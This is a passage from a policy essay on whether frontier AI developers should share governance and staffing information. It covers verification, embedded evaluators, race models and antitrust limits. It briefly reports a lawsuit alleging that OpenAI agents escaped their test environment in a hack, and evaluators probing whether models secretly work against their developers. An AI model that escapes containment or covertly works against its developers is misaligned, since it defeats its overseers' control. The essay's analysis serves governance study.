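They also recommend red teaming, which tests a model rather than the company that built it, and more sharing of AI incidents. An incident report can show a rival how a procedure worked under pressure, including whether staff noticed a problem and who stopped the run. But a company that reports no incidents may have failed to look for them.

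They also recommend that at least one AI developer estimate in great detail the computing power used in a single project, and report on whether others could use the same methods. This addresses the weakness in the Superalignment pledge, because someone could have checked the "20%" figure if there had been an agreed way of counting computing power.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified and that verification alone would not make development responsible. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, is more doubtful about the risk reports that developers write and auditors would check. He does not know how to specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

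### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company monitors every internal use of it and how the company responds to worrying behavior. Apollo, a safety research organization, was seeking to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because nobody can learn how a company responds to a warning by testing its finished model.

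On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, which ABC News reported includes offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others, and Altman called it a "great idea" and pledged the same for OpenAI.

In November, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five elements he thinks effective AI safety legislation needs. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems on their own), and pacing the frontier. A company that volunteers to admit evaluators sends rivals a signal that it is careful, because a company with something to hide would rather not admit them. If the law required every developer to admit evaluators, their presence would no longer set a careful company apart, though their findings still could. The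 law would also cover developers that had volunteered nothing.

Anthropic made its first appointment in October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now work inside the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has given more limited access to SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. It is also arranging work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

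OpenAI followed on November 16 with a safety agreement involving four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

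METR's terms at Anthropic differ a good deal from Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come from Reuters, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
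| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data and models relevant to agreed claims, for agreed periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it cannot provide for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavorable |
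| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions and can explain the limits on its work; OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

Several researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the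 relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the program did not meet the pledge. Altman's promise took only one social media post to make, and rivals could not tell what it was worth until OpenAI published the terms two months later.

### Whether rivals would see the findings

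Rivals can read whatever the evaluators publish. METR has released an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development, and a competitor can learn from it how fast Anthropic is moving as well as how careful it is.

Rivals cannot see all the evidence behind a finding. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each conclusion that rests on such material, but rivals still have to rely on METR's account of what the hidden evidence shows.

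The trust a check builds then depends heavily on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In the Bayesian example, an uncommitted developer passes the check 30% of the time. If a lenient evaluator passed such a developer 70% of the time, Alder's trust would rise only to 0.56, just short of its threshold.

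Using the same evaluator at several companies would make findings easier to compare, but it would also make leaks more likely. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may work for other companies, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

The present arrangements also cover little of what a governance or staffing disclosure would contain. ITPro's account of the four OpenAI assignments concerns models, training and monitoring, and does not mention counting safety staff or testing who can stop a release. METR has more scope at Anthropic, where it may publish findings on the company's practices.

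### The case for unchecked statements

Defenders of ordinary disclosure can reply that a public statement, though easy to make, may do the company serious harm later, because employees, journalists and courts can compare it with what the company does. Kahn could report a gap between OpenAI's words and its conduct because OpenAI had published a figure. Korbak could compare the evaluator program with Altman's phrase "employee-like access".

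Courts may add financial penalties. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, though it had assured the public that it ran the tests under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has been open about the incident. Florida's attorney general has also sued, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that its product was safe.

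The prospect of exposure can make even an unchecked claim more informative. If that prospect cuts the share of uncommitted developers who would make the claim from 80% to 60%, Alder's trust after hearing the claim rises to 0.60 instead of 0.53, which would be enough to make Alder careful.

The strength of this deterrent depends on whether insiders can speak. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their company shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The company removed it in May 2024. A rival should give less weight to a company's public statements if its staff cannot safely contradict them.

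Exposure also takes time. Ten months passed between the Superalignment pledge and Kahn's report, long enough for a competitor to have released a model based on a mistaken belief. The claims in the state lawsuits are unproven, and they concern assurances about testing and product safety, not headcount or vetoes.

Companies that expect to be held legally responsible for their statements may also make them vaguer. A developer that says it takes safety seriously runs almost no risk of a court finding the statement false. It runs a larger risk if it publishes how many chips it will reserve for safety research, how it counts them and when researchers will have them. Because that risk is greatest for a company that doesn't intend to keep its commitment, rivals have some reason to believe a precise statement even before anyone has checked it.

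## The case that knowing more about rivals can make a race riskier

Disclosure can make rivals less careful even when it is accurate and they believe it. A developer that learns its closest rival is almost level may cut back on testing to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known version of this argument. It models a race to build the first powerful AI and finds that the race is safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself.

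### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

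A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, because a team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions.

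Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium for n teams depends on what they know.

| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | When the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (en) for every team | Skill matters little, or there are many teams |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | Every team is weak, so a weak team wins |
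| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the winner, where Δ is its lead over the second team | The top two teams are close |

Suppose Alder and Birch know that Alder is ahead by 0.2, and each has an enmity of 0.5. If both took every precaution, Alder would win and Birch would get a utility of 0.5. But Birch could overtake Alder by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its utility to almost 0.8. Alder could then regain the lead by cutting its own safety slightly, Birch could cut again, and so on.

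The cuts stop when Alder's safety reaches 0.4. To overtake Alder, Birch would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2. Letting Alder win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to Birch, so Birch gives up. Alder wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In general, Birch gains by overtaking when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. Alder can therefore choose total safety without prompting Birch to overtake if its lead is at least 0.5, but with a lead of 0.05 the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

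If neither company knew anything about capabilities and µ were 1, both would choose total safety. Each would see an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting precautions would put that win at risk. If they learned that the gap was only 0.2, the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 60%.

### More information is not always worse

The formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams.

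| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more information increases the danger is broader than their results. In the first row, two teams that know each other's capability are safer than two that know only their own. Companies already know their own capability, so the practical choice is between keeping that information private and making it public. Which is safer depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

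When information is private, a team takes large risks only if it knows it is weak, and it wins only if its rivals are weak too. When information is public, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are close in skill. As µ rises, the chance that two teams are both weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public information does worse in the lower rows. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little, and encouraging secrecy otherwise.

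### Adding luck

In this model the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 in k wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

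In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In a less decisive race, neither side can gain much by cutting safety when the two are close. With public information, a weak competitor can also see that it is too far behind for cutting safety to be worth the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, openness about capability becomes more dangerous as a breakthrough comes closer. Nobody has measured how decisive the frontier AI race is.

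Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress and gave little priority to speed in its own satellite program. The launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its first satellite into orbit four months later. In the race to build long-range missiles, by contrast, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They think credible information might have prevented this race.

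The examples fit the theory but do not test it, because a few cases chosen to illustrate it cannot show how often openness helps. The missile case was also partly a contest to accumulate weapons, which Emery-Xu and colleagues elsewhere distinguish from a race to invent a new one. Khrushchev did disclose information, but it was false and the United States could not check it.

Knowing the size of the gap between rivals can also make a bargain possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. AI companies would find this harder to arrange than states would, because competition law limits when rivals can agree not to compete.

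### When rivals have time to react

Teams in these models choose their safety levels once, so they can't respond to what rivals do later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

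Each firm can then restrain the other by keeping to the pace of safety research while its rival does the same, and racing if the rival does. This works less well if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. After a delay of L, a firm that has secretly raced is ahead by L × (1 − g), where g is the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half, a six-month delay gives that firm a lead worth three months of full-speed development.

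Whether the delay in detecting cheating matters depends on the risk of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, however short the delay. If it is at least (1 − g)α, they can, however long the delay. If the risk is between these limits and never rises above the upper one, they can keep to a safe pace only when the delay is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

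In this middle range, revealing capability makes restraint easier, so the advice is to reveal it, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues advise for a hostile race. The advice differs because of timing, since the threat of a later response does not deter a developer that thinks the next model will settle the race.

Partial openness can be worse than either secrecy or full openness. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels faster, each firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Trust in this model means believing that the rival is rational rather than a firm that will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early,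 because each firm loses little by waiting. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

### Revealing safety practice instead of capability

None of these results applies directly to the proposal to share governance and staffing practices, which concerns how careful a company is. Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each team already predicts its rivals' safety levels correctly, so the teams would learn nothing new from a document about safety practices. Real developers are unsure how careful their rivals are, and the model cannot show what happens when they find out. Armstrong and colleagues do warn in a footnote that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build trust.

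Their payoffs can still show how Birch would respond if it learned Alder's safety level. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if Birch learns that Alder has fixed its safety at 0.9, overtaking is worth almost 0.7 to Birch and letting Alder win is worth only 0.45, so Birch overtakes. If Alder's safety were 0.3, overtaking would be worth less than 0.1 and letting Alder win 0.15, so Birch would let Alder win. Birch is therefore more willing to challenge a leader it knows is careful than one it knows is reckless.

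The challenge may still leave the world safer. Suppose Alder irrevocably commits to total safety and Birch knows this. Birch wins with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20% instead of 60%. Alder gets about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as it got by winning recklessly. With a smaller lead, Alder would prefer to commit. It would refuse if its enmity were 1, because Birch's success would then be worth nothing to it. The original example was dangerous because each company could respond to the other's safety cuts with its own, so it matters whether a developer discloses a practice it can drop next week or one it would struggle to abandon.

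### When trust makes carelessness pay

When Birch is tempted to overtake a careful leader, it is in an anti-coordination game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two drivers heading towards each other on a narrow road are in the same kind of game, since each wants to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't.

Trusting a rival more could make an AI developer less careful. Suppose Birch publishes its safety research and Alder can copy it for free. If neither does the research, both sell unreliable products, and a company that does it alone wins some cautious customers. Alder's payoffs might then be 10 if both are careful, 12 if only Birch is, 6 if only Alder is, and 4 if neither is. If Alder thinks there is a 40% chance that Birch will be careful, its expected payoff is 7.6 from being careful and 7.2 from cutting corners. If reassuring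 news about Birch raises Alder's estimate to 67%, the expected payoffs become about 8.7 and 9.4, so Alder stops being careful.

This can happen only if a company does better by being careful alone than by being careless like its rivals. That seems plausible when being careful means doing research others can reuse, but less plausible when it means delaying a launch, because the careful company alone bears the losses from the delay.

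### When the news is bad

A developer may also learn that its rival takes very few precautions, and conclude that its own caution is pointless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find such an effect when both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side then has less control over the total risk, so it invests less in safety. They also find that a state that takes disasters seriously is less careful when racing one that does not.

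If Alder's initial trust in Birch is reasonable, an honest report may raise or lower that trust, but the average of the possible results must equal the starting value. Under its original payoffs, Alder is careful only when its trust exceeds 0.57. If its trust starts at 0.5 and the report is equally likely to move it to 0.7 or 0.3, the report has an even chance of making Alder careful when it would otherwise have cut corners. If its trust starts at 0.6, Alder is already careful, so a report equally likely to move it to 0.8 or 0.4 cannot improve its conduct and has an even chance of making it careless. By this reasoning, disclosure is more useful in an industry whose members suspect one another than in one where trust already makes them careful.

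*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people react. Pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

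Both preregistered predictions failed. Unsafe play was no less common at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and participants' general risk attitude did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data from 172 pairs. In their fullest model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

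These findings support the worry about bad news. They also count against simple anti-coordination, because players whose rival had been Safe tended to become safer themselves instead of exploiting the rival's caution. However, the findings come from exploratory analysis, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could rely on a rival's caution to prevent a disaster for both.

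### How staffing data can reveal capability

Disclosing governance practices reveals little about capability, because the same executive can stop a release whether the next model is weak or extraordinary. But staffing changes with the work, so a rival can use it to guess what a company will do next. If 60 engineers leave other projects to join the training team, a large training run is probably about to start. If researchers move into prerelease testing, a launch may be weeks away.

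Separate figures can also reveal more together than the company intended. If Birch reports that safety gets 10% of its computing power and, elsewhere, that the safety team has 5,000 chips, a rival can work out that Birch has about 50,000 in total.

Such a leak is most dangerous when the race is closer than the leader thought. Suppose Alder believes it is 0.5 ahead, far enough to choose total safety. Birch's staffing report then shows that the gap is only 0.2, and Birch knows it too. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, Alder's safety falls to 0.4, even if the report is entirely about how well Birch staffs its safety team. A report showing a wider gap than Alder expected would not lower Alder's safety.

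Some of this information is already public, since companies advertise jobs and employees list their roles online. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that a developer loses little or no competitive advantage by publishing what competitors already know. Rivals can also test any model once it is on sale. The sensitive facts are mainly about unreleased models, and a developer can share information in a way that protects those facts.

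| Item | What it could reveal about capability or plans | A safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Almost nothing | Publish in full and announce changes immediately |
| Safety headcount | A sudden rise may mean that a launch is near | A yearly average, in broad bands |
| Specialist roles | New biology or hacking experts hint at what the next model can do | One total for all specialties |
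| Share of computing power | Combined with other figures, the size of the company's whole supply | Confirmation that the share stays above a published minimum |
| Transfers between teams | The start of a training run | A report after the run has ended |

Combining one company's figures over time works better than combining figures from several companies. If Alder, Birch and a third developer publish only their total safety headcount of 600, Alder can subtract its own 200 but cannot tell whether the others have 200 each or 350 and 50, so it learns very little about whether to trust Birch. A yearly total from Birch alone would hide a hiring surge but still show whether Birch had a serious safety team.

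Delaying disclosure hides a company's direction from rivals, but it also hides the fact that a company has stopped being careful. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it, so a rival reading staffing figures a year late would have learned about the change too late to respond. Delays suit facts such as transfers between teams, which lose their competitive value once a model is out, but rivals need to know about the removal of a veto or the closure of a safety team while they can still react.

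An intermediary can receive detailed figures and pass on only a conclusion. For example, it could confirm that Birch has enough qualified staff to run its published tests, without disclosing their specialties or when they joined. It could also handle the capability facts that Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal. They suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten or remove the delay before rivals learn of internal progress. If two developers had agreed on a pace, the evaluator could keep their exact positions private and alert them only when one exceeded it. Alder would then learn of a breach in time to respond, without learning each month how narrow its lead had become.

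## The case that exchanges between rivals harm competition

If two developers agreed on a pace of development and an evaluator told each when the other exceeded it, their arrangement would work much like a cartel. Members of a cartel agree to raise prices or limit output, and they all gain if everyone complies. But each is tempted to cheat, so they need to find out quickly when someone does. Information that helps developers keep to limits the public wants can also help them enforce limits it would reject.

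### How visibility supports a joint restraint

A company in a cartel can win customers by offering secret discounts. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) draws on a theory, dating back to the economist George Stigler in 1964, that collusion tends to break down unless the companies can see one another's actual prices and notice changes fast.

Suppose two companies that sell concrete each earn 10 a month while both charge a high price. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns 16 a month until its rival finds out, after which both cut their prices and earn 6. If the rival takes L months to find out, the company that undercuts earns 72 + 10L over a year, compared with 120 for keeping its price high. Undercutting is more profitable only if it stays hidden for more than 4.8 months. If someone published both companies' prices every three months,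 neither would gain by undercutting, even if the two had never spoken.

Fudenberg and Koh want AI developers to reveal their progress quickly for the same reason. The arithmetic is the same whether the restraint protects the public from a dangerous model or makes the public pay more for a safe one.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat agreements such as price fixing as illegal per se, without weighing any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares the benefits to competition with the harms. This rule usually applies to information exchanges, but an exchange can also be evidence that the companies secretly agreed on something worse.

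Rival developers may not be able to defend these exchanges on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may stop courts from accepting less competition in return for more safety.

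### What happened when Denmark published concrete prices

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave many customers large, confidential discounts. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites and publish them for each company roughly every quarter. It hoped builders would shop around and prices would fall.

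Instead, the average price of the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. Around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, prices jumped by 20–25% between April and July, soon after the first figures came out. Prices at the four sites there had differed from their average by up to 30%, but that gap shrank to 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

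Albaek and colleagues considered several ordinary explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. A shortage of capacity was unlikely, because in 1987 the plants had produced over 50% more while using only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. Albaek and colleagues concluded that publication let the companies compete less intensely. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

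The study had no comparison region where prices stayed secret, and the authority refused to release its figures from before 1994. Some of the increase might have happened anyway. But prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the sites, and in northern Jutland, where producers may have competed little locally even before publication. Albaek and colleagues also cite research that found American rail freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms.

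The Danish figures were useful to the companies partly because they were reliable. A company that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, so Albaek and colleagues doubt that the companies' reports to their own trade association would have been credible without expensive monitoring. The authority avoided this problem by using invoices. Outside checks make a developer's safety claims more believable, but they could also make an agreement to limit competition easier to enforce.

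### Which disclosures carry the most legal risk

The risk of an exchange depends on how much rivals learn from it about things they compete over, such as prices, output, costs and strategy. AI developers do not compete over which executive approves a release, so sharing that information is less risky than concrete companies sharing their prices. Sharing plans is riskier than sharing past facts because rivals can adjust to plans in advance. Private exchanges are riskier than publication because customers and workers cannot use the information, although the Danish case shows that publication can cause harm too.

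The ranking below applies these principles to governance and staffing. It is a rough guide, since the details of an exchange can change its legality.

| Item | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves releases and who can stop a training run | Low | It reveals almost nothing about prices, output or pay |
| Board oversight, reporting lines and channels for concerns | Low | They describe how a company decides, not what it will sell |
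| Last year's total safety headcount | Low to moderate | It is a past fact, but rivals compete for the same workers |
| Share of computing power for safety | Moderate | With other figures, it can reveal costs and training capacity |
| Current vacancies by specialty | Moderate to high | They show which workers a company is trying to hire |
| Pay and future hiring plans | High | Rivals could use them to hold down wages or avoid bidding for staff |
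| Release dates and planned pauses | High | Rivals could use them to limit output together |

Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, also places discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation close to the limit of what the law allows. Any company may slow down on its own, but an agreement to slow down carries more legal risk. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an illegal restriction of output.

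Sharing staffing information is risky because employers compete for workers as well as customers. In September 2010 the Justice Department settled a case against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. The department alleged that pairs of these companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, depriving those employees of job offers and bargaining power. The settlement banned such agreements for five years but imposed no fine. In 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel settled a later lawsuit by employees for $415 million.

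That case concerned agreements, but exchanging information can also break the law. In guidelines from January 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned employers that sharing information about pay or other working conditions with competitors can be illegal if it is likely to harm competition, even if the employers intended no harm or used an intermediary. An industry body that collected safety researchers' salaries from every developer could therefore create a legal problem.

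Suppose Alder learns how many safety researchers Birch plans to hire next year and what it will pay them. Alder could then offer its own researchers just enough to stop them leaving. This would also weaken Amodei's race to the top, which relies on competition for recruits. Alder does not need these details to judge whether Birch can test its own models properly. It could judge that nearly as well from last year's headcount and a description of the team's work.

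### The dispute over an exemption

Developers and officials disagree about whether competition law allows enough cooperation on safety. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without risking accusations of illegal collusion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But Lehane said in September 2026 that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal.

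Lehane's position is hard to reconcile with developers' earlier statements. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists OpenAI among the companies that had suggested over several years that antitrust concerns were a barrier to cooperation on security. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or Lehane may have meant only the talks then under way.

Most of the officials who have commented are skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the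 law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thinks existing law is sufficient but has invited developers to bring him specific concerns.

Woodward pointed to a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014, companies were reluctant to warn one another about attacks because their lawyers feared antitrust claims. The Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement saying that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of this kind. The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq notes that the statement is a good model for sharing vulnerabilities but does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. It is also an imperfect model for sharing governance and staffing information, because such information does not help a company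 repel an attack.

Companies can also use the Justice Department's business review process, in which they describe a plan and the Department tells them how it regards the plan under antitrust law. Alder and Birch could submit a list of the governance facts they wanted to exchange and explain who would see them. These reviews often take months, according to Just Security, so the process suits a regular exchange with a fixed form better than an urgent warning.

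Neither option would fully protect a company. Agency guidance does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive. Private claims can be large, as the no-poaching cases show. Companies also have less general guidance because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty prevents useful conversations. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which another company copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. The Just Security piece that quotes him also reports that employees of leading developers have cited their lawyers' caution at off-the-record meetings. But developers benefit from fewer legal restrictions, and companies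 that do not want to cooperate can use their lawyers' caution as an excuse. The piece was also written by people who helped develop a proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of the resulting bill.

The experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 mostly opposed an exemption but favored guidance. One argued that agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

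### What the Banks–Schiff bill would protect

The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed is narrower than a general permission to cooperate on safety. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk: theft or misuse of AI by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, and unauthorized access to AI systems.

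Companies could exchange information and assistance to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. In either case, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the risks overall.

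The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The bill's text states that the exemption does not permit such conduct in exchanges of information, but it has no matching statement for coordinated delays. Companies would still have to prove that a delay was for safety, but a critic could reasonably ask for the same explicit limits on delays.

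An earlier version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required notice of a delay to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. On July 13, Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the annual defense bill, but the Senate did not take it up that day (Congressional Record, 2026). They introduced the separate bill on July 23.

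Its later status is less clear. In mid-September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal was part of the defense bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Neither report said that Congress had passed it, and Bloomberg considered any AI proposal unlikely to pass before the end of 2026.

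The bill does not mention governance, reporting lines, headcount or the share of computing power used for safety. The word "personnel" appears only in its definition of assistance. A company could therefore lend engineers to a rival to help contain a threat, but the bill does not specify whether the company could tell the rival how many engineers it employs.

Some governance information would probably qualify. For example, Birch might tell Alder who can shut down a training run if an AI agent escapes its test environment, which relates directly to loss of control, one of the listed risks. A general account of Birch's board and safety team, meant to persuade Alder that Birch is trustworthy, would be harder to defend. The companies would have to prove that the account's purpose was almost entirely to reduce a listed risk.

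The limits on how companies use information create another difficulty, because Alder wants to know about Birch's safety practices partly to decide how long to test its own model. If Birch's practices are sound and Alder finishes its tests, Alder can argue that it used the information to reduce a risk. If Birch's practices are poor and Alder rushes its release in response, it has used the information to compete and could lose the exemption.

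The bill would almost certainly not protect exchanges of pay information, because wages are a cost and the bill does not permit exchanges of cost information. Sharing hiring plans would also be hard to justify. The bill would therefore do little for this proposal, since it would probably not exempt the riskiest staffing facts, and the safest governance facts barely need an exemption.

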